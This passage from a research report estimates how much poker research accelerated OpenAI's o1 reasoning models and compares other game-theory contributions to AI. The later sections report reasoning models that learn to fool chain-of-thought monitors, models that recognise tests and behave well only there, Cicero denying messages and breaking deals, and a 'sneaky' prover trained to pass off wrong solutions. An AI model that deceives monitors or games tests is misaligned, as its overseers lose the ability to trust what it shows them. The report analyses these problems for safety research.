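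OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years before Brown joined. He told Sequoia Capital that much of the research had failed and that the company kept investing despite early setbacks. OpenAI says that Giambattista Parascandolo, another foundational contributor to o1, laid some of the groundwork for reasoning in large language models. The team would probably have reached its goal without any one of its members.

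How much time the team would have lost without Brown depends on when it would have tried longer thinking. Suppose the team had five promising ideas for teaching a model to backtrack, including longer thinking, and needed six weeks to test each, one after another. If nobody argued for longer thinking, the team would on average test it third, after 12 weeks on other ideas. If Brown moved it to the front, he saved about three months. He saved less if the team could test several ideas at once, and more if it would have dismissed longer thinking as too simple to try.

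OpenAI may also have discovered the idea without anyone proposing it, if its models' answers grew longer during training as R1-Zero's did. A fixed length limit could have hidden this growth for a time.

A later start might not have delayed the release by the same amount. OpenAI took about ten months to get from conclusive results to o1-preview. Brown said that even a simple idea takes a lot of work to scale, and gave the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 as a comparison. Lightman said that much of the difficulty is engineering. Some of that work, such as building software for large training runs, could have gone ahead while the team was looking for the best method. If the breakthrough had come three months later, the release might have been delayed by only one or two months.

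But OpenAI also had to decide whether to expand the project. If its leaders had shared the doubts of the researcher who left, they could have kept the project small for another half a year. This seems less likely than a short delay, because they had supported it through earlier failures, but it is the most plausible way one person's absence could have delayed the project by many months.

### Estimates in months

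The ranges below are this report's own estimates of what would have happened without the poker work. They are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably choose ranges several months earlier or later.

| What is missing | Delay | Most likely | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker research | 0–9 months | About 3 | Go still teaches the value of thinking time, but nobody with Brown's experience presses for it |
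| The authors at OpenAI | 0–6 months | About 2 | The team finds longer thinking itself, or Brown promotes it at a rival |
| The o1 release | 4–15 months | About 8 | Rivals have strong base models but no public proof that the approach works |

The low estimate of the delay without o1's release is based on R1. DeepSeek needed just over four months with o1 as an example, and it would hardly have been faster without one. The high estimate assumes that no rival saw conclusive results until the end of 2024, and that the first to do so then took as long as OpenAI had, which was up to eleven months. That gives a date of late November 2025, about 15 months after o1-preview. The eight-month estimate assumes that DeepSeek or Google, which had both published important parts of the method by August 2024, would have combined them in the first half of 2025.

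If the poker researchers had worked elsewhere, the estimated delay is zero to six months. It could be zero because OpenAI's team may have been about to try longer thinking anyway. Six months allows for a slower search and some hesitation over resources. OpenAI itself could have been delayed longer, but a rival would then have begun to catch up, especially one that had hired Brown.

Without any poker research, the range is slightly wider. Alexander Wei and Lerer might also have taken other paths, and no laboratory would have had an example of search working with hidden information. The difference is small because AlphaGo and AlphaProof also showed the benefit of more thinking time. A nine-month delay would require both OpenAI and its rivals to have underrated the approach for a long time.

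Dated records of OpenAI's experiments would narrow these ranges more than further interviews would. If the team had already planned a run with much longer chains of thought before Brown arrived in mid-2023, the estimated delay without him would be close to zero. If it had spent months on other ideas and scheduled no such run, six months would look too low for OpenAI, and the delay for everyone else would depend on how quickly its rivals progressed.

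## How much capability an earlier arrival was worth

Without poker research, the most likely result would have been a delay of about three months. That delay would have mattered more if reasoning models were far better than the models before them, and less if rivals could soon have made up the lost time.

### The first gains

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o in September 2024. The scores below are for one attempt at each question. The figure for Codeforces, a programming contest site, is the percentage of human competitors the model outranked.

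| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces | 11% | 62% | 89% |

The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o 12% on the AIME, and the 9.3% comes from its appendix.

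The gains were uneven. On the science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics but only 8 in biology. OpenAI's human graders strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on abstract visual puzzles, reported only modest scores for the new models on its test.

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. A short delay would therefore have held back the weaker models first.

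### The gain in training compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve to show how the scores of OpenAI's models rise with pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

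On GPQA Diamond, the estimated gain from reasoning training was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Across three tests and two families of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute used for training.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking time. The two effects were about equal. Because they multiply, splitting a combined factor of 10 equally gives each a factor of just over 3.

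Brown's figure for search in poker was a 1,000- to 100,000-fold increase in model size. Epoch AI's figure refers to training compute, but converting one to the other would widen the gap, because developers usually also train larger models on more text. The increase in thinking was different too, since extended thinking made Claude write 10 to 20 times as much, while the poker programs went from acting almost instantly to computing for many seconds. The poker result may have been a good reason to try longer thinking, but it was a poor guide to how large the first gains would be.

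Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. The one for Claude assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The method also ignores other improvements in training, which could make the estimates too low. The benefit depends on the task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

### From months to index points

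The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In the edition Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-preview scores 135.8, with a 90% interval from 132.2 to 139.3.

Only part of the rise from 130 to 135.8 was due to reasoning. Models without reasoning training were gaining about 6 points a year, or about 1.5 points over those 12 weeks. In October 2024 a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without reasoning, reached 134.3. The difference became much clearer in December, when the full o1 scored 142.7, 7.5 points above the best model without reasoning training.

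A delay would also have postponed the faster growth that followed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the best score at 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. If reasoning models caused the whole increase, each month without them cost

(15.5 − 8.3) / 12 = 0.6 points

A year's delay would then cost about 7 points, or five and a half months of progress at the faster rate.

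Epoch AI's newer analysis fits one line to the leading reasoning models and another to the leading models without reasoning. With *t* as the number of years since o1-preview's release, its trend tables give approximately

without reasoning: 132.6 + 6.4*t*

with reasoning: 137.3 + 14.2*t*

The second line starts 4.7 points above the first, and its lead grows by 7.8 points a year. Suppose reasoning models had arrived *d* years later, with the same jump and the same growth. Until they arrived, the best available model would have been 4.7 + 7.8*t* points behind the actual best, where *t* is the number of years since the actual arrival. Their arrival would then have narrowed the gap by 4.7 points, to a lasting 7.8*d* points.

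| Delay | Gap just before reasoning models arrive | Lasting gap | Lasting gap in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (the poker authors work elsewhere) | 6.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.1 |
| 3 months (no poker research) | 6.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 |
| 8 months (OpenAI never releases o1) | 9.9 points | 5.2 points | 4.4 |
| 12 months | 12.5 points | 7.8 points | 6.6 |

Most of the loss from a short delay would therefore have been temporary. People would have had noticeably weaker models for three months, and after that the best models would have been about seven weeks behind where they are now.

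These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's earlier analysis gives a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one. If that ratio is *k*, each month of delay sets progress back by 1 − 1/*k* months, so a three-month delay sets it back by between 0.7 and 2 months.

The scale is another source of doubt. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. Converting points to months doesn't solve this problem, because a different scale could change how much growth appears to have sped up.

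### Other explanations for the faster growth

Epoch AI's best estimate is that the faster growth began on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the 90% interval ends on 19 August. Taken literally, these dates mean that reasoning models didn't start the acceleration.

But the method requires the slow line and the fast line to meet at the break. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the fitted lines would have to meet before the jump. This happens in Epoch AI's newer analysis, where the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, even though Epoch AI drew them on the assumption that reasoning models made the difference. The early break date is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

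It's harder to rule out other changes that happened at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for the two kinds of model did best on three of four measures. However, Epoch AI noted that developers were also using more reinforcement learning and inference compute in those months, and its method can't separate these causes. Some of this investment might have happened, and produced gains, without o1.

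Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML that allows a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the loss from a delay may have been smaller in other kinds of work.

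The line for models without reasoning is also an uncertain guide to what would have happened if reasoning models had arrived later. It is based on ten models and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which scored 137.6, a point more than o1-mini had scored five months earlier. If laboratories had had no better use for their money, they might have improved such models faster than they did. Each extra point a year on this line reduces the estimated capability lost to a year's delay by one point.

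Late starters might also have caught up, because they would have had better base models and more chips than OpenAI had in 2024 and could have made the early improvements faster. If their scores had grown by 17 points a year instead of 14.2, they would have closed a gap of 1.9 points in about eight months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* supports the idea that followers move quickly, estimating that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. But that estimate describes laboratories repeating what others have already done, and without o1 the whole field would have been late, with nobody ahead to learn from.

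A lasting gap could also widen if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. According to Globaia, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Any such speedup was probably much weaker in 2024, so it adds little to the effect of a three-month delay then.

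### Task length as a second measure

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, had a horizon of 30 minutes. The intervals around these figures are wide, from 12 to 41 minutes for o1-preview and from 14 to 59 for Claude, so on this measure the first reasoning model wasn't clearly ahead of the best existing model. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

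Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that growth in time horizons became about 40% faster in October 2024, a date that fits o1-preview better than April does. At that ratio, a three-month delay means losing a little under one month of progress. The 2026 report found a larger change: reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on the measures that accelerated. At those ratios, the same delay would lose between one and a half and two months.

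If horizons double every three months, a three-month delay in the arrival of reasoning models would cut the length of tasks a model could handle from two hours to about 75 to 100 minutes. Newer results can't narrow this range much, because models had reached about 17 hours by April 2026 and METR considers its measurements less reliable above 16 hours.

### The cost of longer thinking

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has studied the economics of inference compute, objected in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's graphs leave out the cost of having a model do the work. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but longer thinking costs money each time. An extra $100 million spent on training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the model gives a billion of them, while a dollar's worth of extra thinking adds a dollar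 to every answer, however many people use the model.

According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues elsewhere in the same series that most of the recent gains came from inference compute and that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training. If he is right, index scores overstate what the public gained from reasoning models, since many people couldn't afford to use them at full strength. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026).

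Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's analysis but disputes how long the burden of inference costs lasts, because the price of a given level of capability falls rapidly. It adds that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably made it more efficient since o1.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the ratio of the models' costs to the cost of human labour, measured at each leading model's time horizon, hadn't risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why total cost can mislead. If a model costs $5 for a one-hour task and $50 for a ten-hour task, and a person costs $100 and $1,000,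 the model's cost has risen tenfold but is still a twentieth of the person's.

Redwood Research's evidence is a good answer to the fear that longer tasks will make AI labour uneconomic, but it matters less for a delay of a few months in 2024. During the delay, people would have missed the period when reasoning models were most expensive and many would have used them sparingly. Afterwards, they would have paid somewhat more than they actually did for the same capability, because prices would have started to fall later.

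### What would count as large

There is no agreed threshold for a large speedup, but one can be compared with the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A speedup worth six months of progress would be nearly as big as that average gap, so it could reasonably be called large. On the newer index figures, a delay would have to last about 11 months to lose six months of progress.

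The poker research doesn't reach this threshold. Even the highest estimate, a delay of nine months, comes to about five months of progress. The central estimate of 1.6 months is roughly the usual interval between record-setting models. The lasting gap would be only 1.9 points, which would be hard to see in the data because Epoch AI expects new leading models to score within about three points of the trend.

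A speedup of that size still matters to a company. OpenAI had about four months between o1-preview and R1, and could have lost most of that lead if it alone had been delayed. The speedup also mattered to people who test models for dangerous abilities. The 4.7-point jump equaled almost nine months of progress at the older rate, and three more months to prepare for it could have helped them.

A difference of seven weeks would matter little to lawmakers, whose rules take years to write. They have more reason to care about how reasoning models gained their abilities. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute would have treated o1 much like GPT-4o, although on some tests o1 performed like a model trained with ten times the compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the policy consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference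 compute to serve customers or to train further models, a question that would have been the same if o1 had come out three months later.

A small speedup could be enough to justify funding research like Brown's. The computing for Libratus cost about $100,000, while seven weeks of progress would benefit everyone who uses the leading models.

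## Whether this is the clearest case of game theory feeding frontier AI

Seven weeks of progress is a modest gain, but poker could still be the clearest example of game theory contributing to today's leading models if other examples contributed less or are harder to trace. Researchers have brought game theory into machine learning in several other ways, some of which used far more of its mathematics than o1 appears to.

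### Four tests

A clear case should pass four tests:

1. Records show who carried the idea into AI development, and how.
2. The idea belongs to game theory proper, such as equilibrium, regret or the best reply to an opponent. Someone who learns to manage computer memory while writing a chess program hasn't learned game theory.
3. Leading models improved by an amount that somebody has measured.
4. The improvement would probably not have come soon by another route.

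The people involved provide strong evidence that poker research influenced o1. Brown publicly described the lesson he took from poker before he joined OpenAI, and Lightman, who had no stake in poker, remembers him pressing it on the o1 team. But the lesson itself, "let the program think for longer", is weak evidence of game theory's influence because it involves neither an equilibrium nor an opponent.

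Brown's theorems play no known part in o1. A defender could reply that game theory drew him to poker in the first place, which is a reason to credit the field that trained him.

The other two tests give mixed results. Epoch AI has measured how much reasoning models gained, but poker's share of that gain is only an estimate, expressed in months. Researchers could also have learned the same lesson from Go.

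### Self-play in Go

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, which in a two-player zero-sum game moves towards minimax play. The links to frontier AI are easy to trace, since Sutskever co-wrote the first AlphaGo paper and Google DeepMind reused AlphaZero's training method in AlphaProof.

However, Go requires only a small part of game theory. Because both players can see every stone, neither ever has to bluff or randomise, and a program could in principle find the best move by working backwards from the end of the game. Most of what game theorists have added since the 1920s deals with situations where that is impossible.

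There is also no public evidence that today's leading language models learn by playing against an opponent. DeepSeek tried a training cycle modelled on AlphaGo Zero's and gave it up. Brown told Francois Chaubard, in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, that learning from scratch, without human data, dominated reinforcement learning from about 2017 to 2021. It worked badly in the video game StarCraft, he thought, because players have so many possible actions. Pre-training on internet text then proved much more useful for language models.

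### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a game into the training itself. One network, the generator, makes images. Another, the discriminator, sees a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. They play a zero-sum game with the payoff

*V* = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

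where *x* is a real image, *z* is the random input from which the generator makes a fake one, and *D* is the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator tries to raise *V* and the generator tries to lower it.

Suppose 60% of the real pictures show cats and 40% show dogs, while the generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs, all of them lifelike. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated pictures, its best estimate of the chance that a cat picture is real is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. For a dog picture, it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The generator therefore does better by making more dogs. It has nothing left to gain when its proportions match the real ones and the discriminator's best estimate is 50% for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the equilibrium.

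The networks don't always reach it. They can cycle instead, much as two players using regret matching do before their strategies are averaged. Even so, adversarial networks were the best image generators for several years, until Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) at OpenAI reported better results from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step.

The adversarial method is still used as a supporting technique. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used it to turn a video diffusion model into one that generates video in a single step. The method never suited language models, because the generator learns from the discriminator through small adjustments to its output, such as making a pixel slightly darker, and words can't be adjusted by small amounts.

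In its content, this is a much better case than poker, because the training is meant to reach the equilibrium. But Goodfellow was a deep learning researcher using a concept that had been in textbooks for decades, and no game theorist brought the idea to machine learning.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers often show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers.

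A single score can't represent every set of preferences. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B and C as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever scores the reward model assigns, it gets at least one of these majorities wrong.

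Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a different method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and treated the choice of answers as a game won by the player whose answer people prefer. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, a mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time.

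This case also has a strong link to game research. Rémi Munos, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot had all worked on DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to play Stratego, a game of hidden information, at an expert level by moving towards an equilibrium. They brought mathematics from that work to language models.

The evidence is weakest for an effect on leading models. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text. Rosset and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft developed a successor, *Direct Nash Optimization*, that raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33%, as judged by a language model, which is a large gain for a small model. But DeepSeek's 2025 account of R1 describes ordinary reward models for helpfulness and safety, and there is no public sign that other leading developers have replaced theirs with a Nash method.

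### The Consensus Game

The method that draws most directly on Brown's own mathematics gets better answers from a language model that has already been trained. A model may give one answer when asked a question directly but choose another when shown several possible answers and asked which is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats these two ways of asking as players in a game.

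The generator receives a question and a secret instruction to answer either correctly or incorrectly. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator had. Both score a point if the guess is right, so the game rewards them for agreeing.

They could agree on nonsense, such as treating "Paris" as the wrong answer about the capital of France and "Lyon" as the right one. Either convention is an equilibrium, like driving on the left or the right. The researchers prevented this the same way as in Diplomacy, by penalizing moves away from the model's original probabilities. A regret-based algorithm then finds a strategy for each side, and the answers they settle on become the final ranking.

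With this procedure, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat the 65-billion-parameter version on several tests. Three of the four researchers, Athul Paul Jacob, Gabriele Farina and Jacob Andreas, had written the piKL paper with Brown. Farina had also studied under Sandholm.

People who had worked with Brown applied regret minimisation from games to language models in the same year that he joined OpenAI, but o1 doesn't seem to use it. R1 reached o1's level without a regret-minimisation step, and no leading developer has announced that its models use one. Reasoning models may have removed much of the need for it, since they can check an answer in several ways within a single chain of thought.

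### Prover-verifier games

OpenAI has also designed its own game for language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and a large model, the prover, to play two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role.

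After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool, and people working under time pressure could check the helpful solutions more accurately. When OpenAI optimised a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes.

OpenAI hasn't said that it trains its released models with this game. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which had a similar purpose but involved no opponent.

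### How the cases compare

| Case | People and ideas | Game theory proper | Effect on leading models | Hard to reach another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker and o1 | Well documented | Little or none | Large for reasoning models, but poker's share is an estimate | Probably not |
| Self-play in Go | Well documented | Some | Measured in AlphaProof, not in general language models | Partly |
| Adversarial networks | Ideas only | Central | Large for image generators until about 2021 | For some years |
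| Nash learning | Well documented | Central | None known | No, reward models do a similar job |
| Consensus Game | Well documented | Central | None known | Probably not |
| Prover-verifier games | Well documented | Central | None known | Unclear |

None of the six cases passes every test. Those with the most game theory have had little visible effect on today's leading models, while o1 had a very large effect but contains little identifiable game theory.

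Adversarial networks come closest to passing all four if the leading image generators of the late 2010s count as frontier AI. If the term covers only today's general-purpose models, poker is the best-documented case of influence from a game researcher. But "game theory feeding frontier AI" is a generous description of that case, because the lesson Brown brought was about computation.

The table also favours published work. A laboratory could be using Nash learning in a flagship model without telling anyone, and a single technical report confirming this could move that case above poker.

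### OpenAI's multi-agent work

Brown now works on systems in which many copies of a model tackle a task together. Game research could influence leading models again through this work, which seems closer to its subject because game theory studies how decision-makers interact.

In Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown said that models keep improving as they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. Several agents can shorten the wait by working in parallel, as a team of people would. They use computation less efficiently than one agent, because none of them has all the context.

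Xu (许), in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese translation of the same interview, reports that GPT-5.6 uses four agents by default in its "Ultra" mode. Brown considered it OpenAI's first model with a true multi-agent system. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, and the tradeoff with 16 agents is similar but slightly less efficient. Web research is easy to divide among agents, but Brown suspected that writing a novel can hardly be divided at all.

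On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced its largest public test of the approach. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, with a version in Lean.

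*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, produced 130 billion tokens and had a proof after 88 hours. A different model needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the tokens would have cost about $22 million at retail prices. OpenAI had started the effort on 1 September because of a false rumour that someone else had solved two of the prize problems.

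The run averaged 13 million tokens per agent. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 years. A single agent would have needed that long if dividing the work wasted no effort. But if speed doubled only each time the number of agents quadrupled, as in the GPT-5.6 figures, 10,000 agents would have been 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent could have finished in about a year. Nobody knows which estimate is closer. Brown said OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent and that experiments at this scale cost too much to repeat systematically.

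### Whether the proof holds up

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Lean's check doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the proof in OpenAI's paper and the Lean proof are different arguments. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five.

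They used school algebra to demonstrate the general problem. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression incorrectly as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the successful check did not test the original argument.

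Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes OpenAI's theorem but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* judged the mismatch unlikely to be fatal and reported OpenAI's suggestion that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

By late November 2026, the Clay institute had said only that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would take time. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

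OpenAI's result also depends on an outside force pushing the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, but *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) pointed out that the result left the question open for a fluid without one. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed to have answered that question. Other mathematicians can't fully check the proof until Buckmaster and Alpöge release a file of numerical data.

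### How much credit the agents deserve

Even if the theorem stands, multi-agent methods may have contributed little to it. According to Xu, Brown said he wouldn't give them even 10% of the credit. He thought they attracted attention because they were new and flashy, and that what mattered was a very strong general model that could work for a long time. His assessment is more convincing because multi-agent systems are his own field.

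OpenAI's next release of math results supports him. In October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Outsiders can't yet confirm this, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model themselves.

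It is also unclear whether the agents' teamwork involves any game theory. They were all working toward the same proof, so bluffing or guarding against each other would have served no purpose. Hanabi is a closer comparison than poker, but OpenAI hasn't said that it uses methods from Hanabi research. Xu says the agents divided up the work, checked each other and formed layers of coordination on their own. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that earlier multi-agent research had relied too much on hand-made rules and that his team was taking a very different approach.

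Brown added that the team is interested in competition as well as cooperation. His long-term argument is that people in prehistoric times had much the same brains as people today, and that the differences between their lives and ours come from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years. If AI agents develop in that way, with conflicting aims, game theory would have much more to contribute. For now, this case resembles o1, with a clear link through Brown but little visible game theory. Other companies were also building multi-agent systems by 2025, so the general idea didn't depend on him.

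### Cicero as a model for safe systems

The same people and ideas may also have made AI safer. After Cicero's release, and before o1, several safety researchers told Brown that its design might be a good way to make AI systems safe. Its planner steered what the language model wrote, and people could read the planner's orders to see what Cicero was trying to do.

This control was limited. Brown told Latent Space that Cicero sometimes denied writing a message that was still visible in the chat. The other players assumed it was tired, drunk or joking. Cicero also broke deals. A separate planner can't prevent that if it can choose a better move after the language model has made a promise.

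OpenAI didn't carry this design over to o1. A reasoning model has no separate list of intended actions to compare with its output, so anyone who wants to know its plans has to rely on its chain of thought.

### Chains of thought that people can read

Brown thinks reasoning in ordinary language is the best case for safety, because researchers can check it for signs of a bad plan before the model acts. A larger model that answered immediately might be just as capable, but researchers would have no reasoning to check.

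He also thinks this advantage is shrinking. According to Xu, he said in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeing signs that chains of thought were becoming harder to monitor and was still trying to understand why. One likely cause is how developers respond to what they read. Penalising a model for writing "I'll cheat on this test" may make it less likely to cheat, or only less likely to write that it will. The Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen said in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that reinforcement learning increases both self-serving reasoning and a model's ability to fool a monitor.

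Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In Brown's example, researchers give a model a mathematics problem and leave the answer in a nearby folder. The model doesn't look in the folder because it recognises the trap. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it would behave if it didn't recognise the situation as a test.

This evidence comes mainly from people who work on the problem, without published measurements, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. But it fits a 2024 study in which Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. They designed their game to counter this effect.

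### The budget for safety tests

Brown's clearest contribution to safety uses the same argument as his work on poker. If a model's ability depends on how much it computes before it acts, a safety test measures that ability only for the amount of computation used in the test.

According to Brown's 2026 slides, tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, typically cost less than $100. A state could easily spend $10 million, or 100,000 times as much. A developer might judge a model safe to release because it failed a dangerous task at the lower budget, even though it would have succeeded at the higher one.

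Limiting what each user can spend on a query isn't enough. In an example from Brown's interview with Chaubard, a developer caps each query at $10, but someone combines many queries into a $1,000 attempt. This wasn't a serious problem with GPT-3, because a thousand calls to it would not have produced something much more intelligent.

Brown suggests that testers measure performance at several budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. He also sees heavy spending as a way to get early warning. A capability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year, so a laboratory that pays the higher price now has time to prepare before the capability becomes widely affordable.

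Long tasks are harder to test in this way, because the only sure way to find out how a model behaves after a month is to run it for a month. Xu reports Brown's concern that new models now appear about every two months. If they can soon work on three-month tasks, developers won't have time to finish a full test before the next release.

The argument also applies to security, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, still needs a great deal of computing power to run the model at full strength. Brown concludes in his slides that inference capacity is strategically undervalued, although securing the weights "still matters enormously."

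### Debate

In o1's case, any benefit to safety was a by-product. Safety was the aim of *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, applied game theory to the problem of how people can supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves.

Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. One wins and the other loses, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, the setting in which self-play has its best guarantees. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

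A debate can also shorten a very long argument. To prove that a chess position is winning, a player might have to show a reply to every possible defence. In a debate, the opponent names the defence that seems strongest, and the judge needs to follow only that line. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle a much larger class of problems by judging a debate than by reading a single proof.

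They tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits, where the judge was a program that could see only six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and asked questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

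Brown's objection to self-play in mathematics was that winning an invented game needn't teach a model anything useful. Debate is an attempt to design a game that does, but it works only if judges can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into so many parts that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a new form of debate to deal with this, but their guarantee holds only under certain assumptions. There is no public sign that a leading developer relies on debate to supervise its main models.

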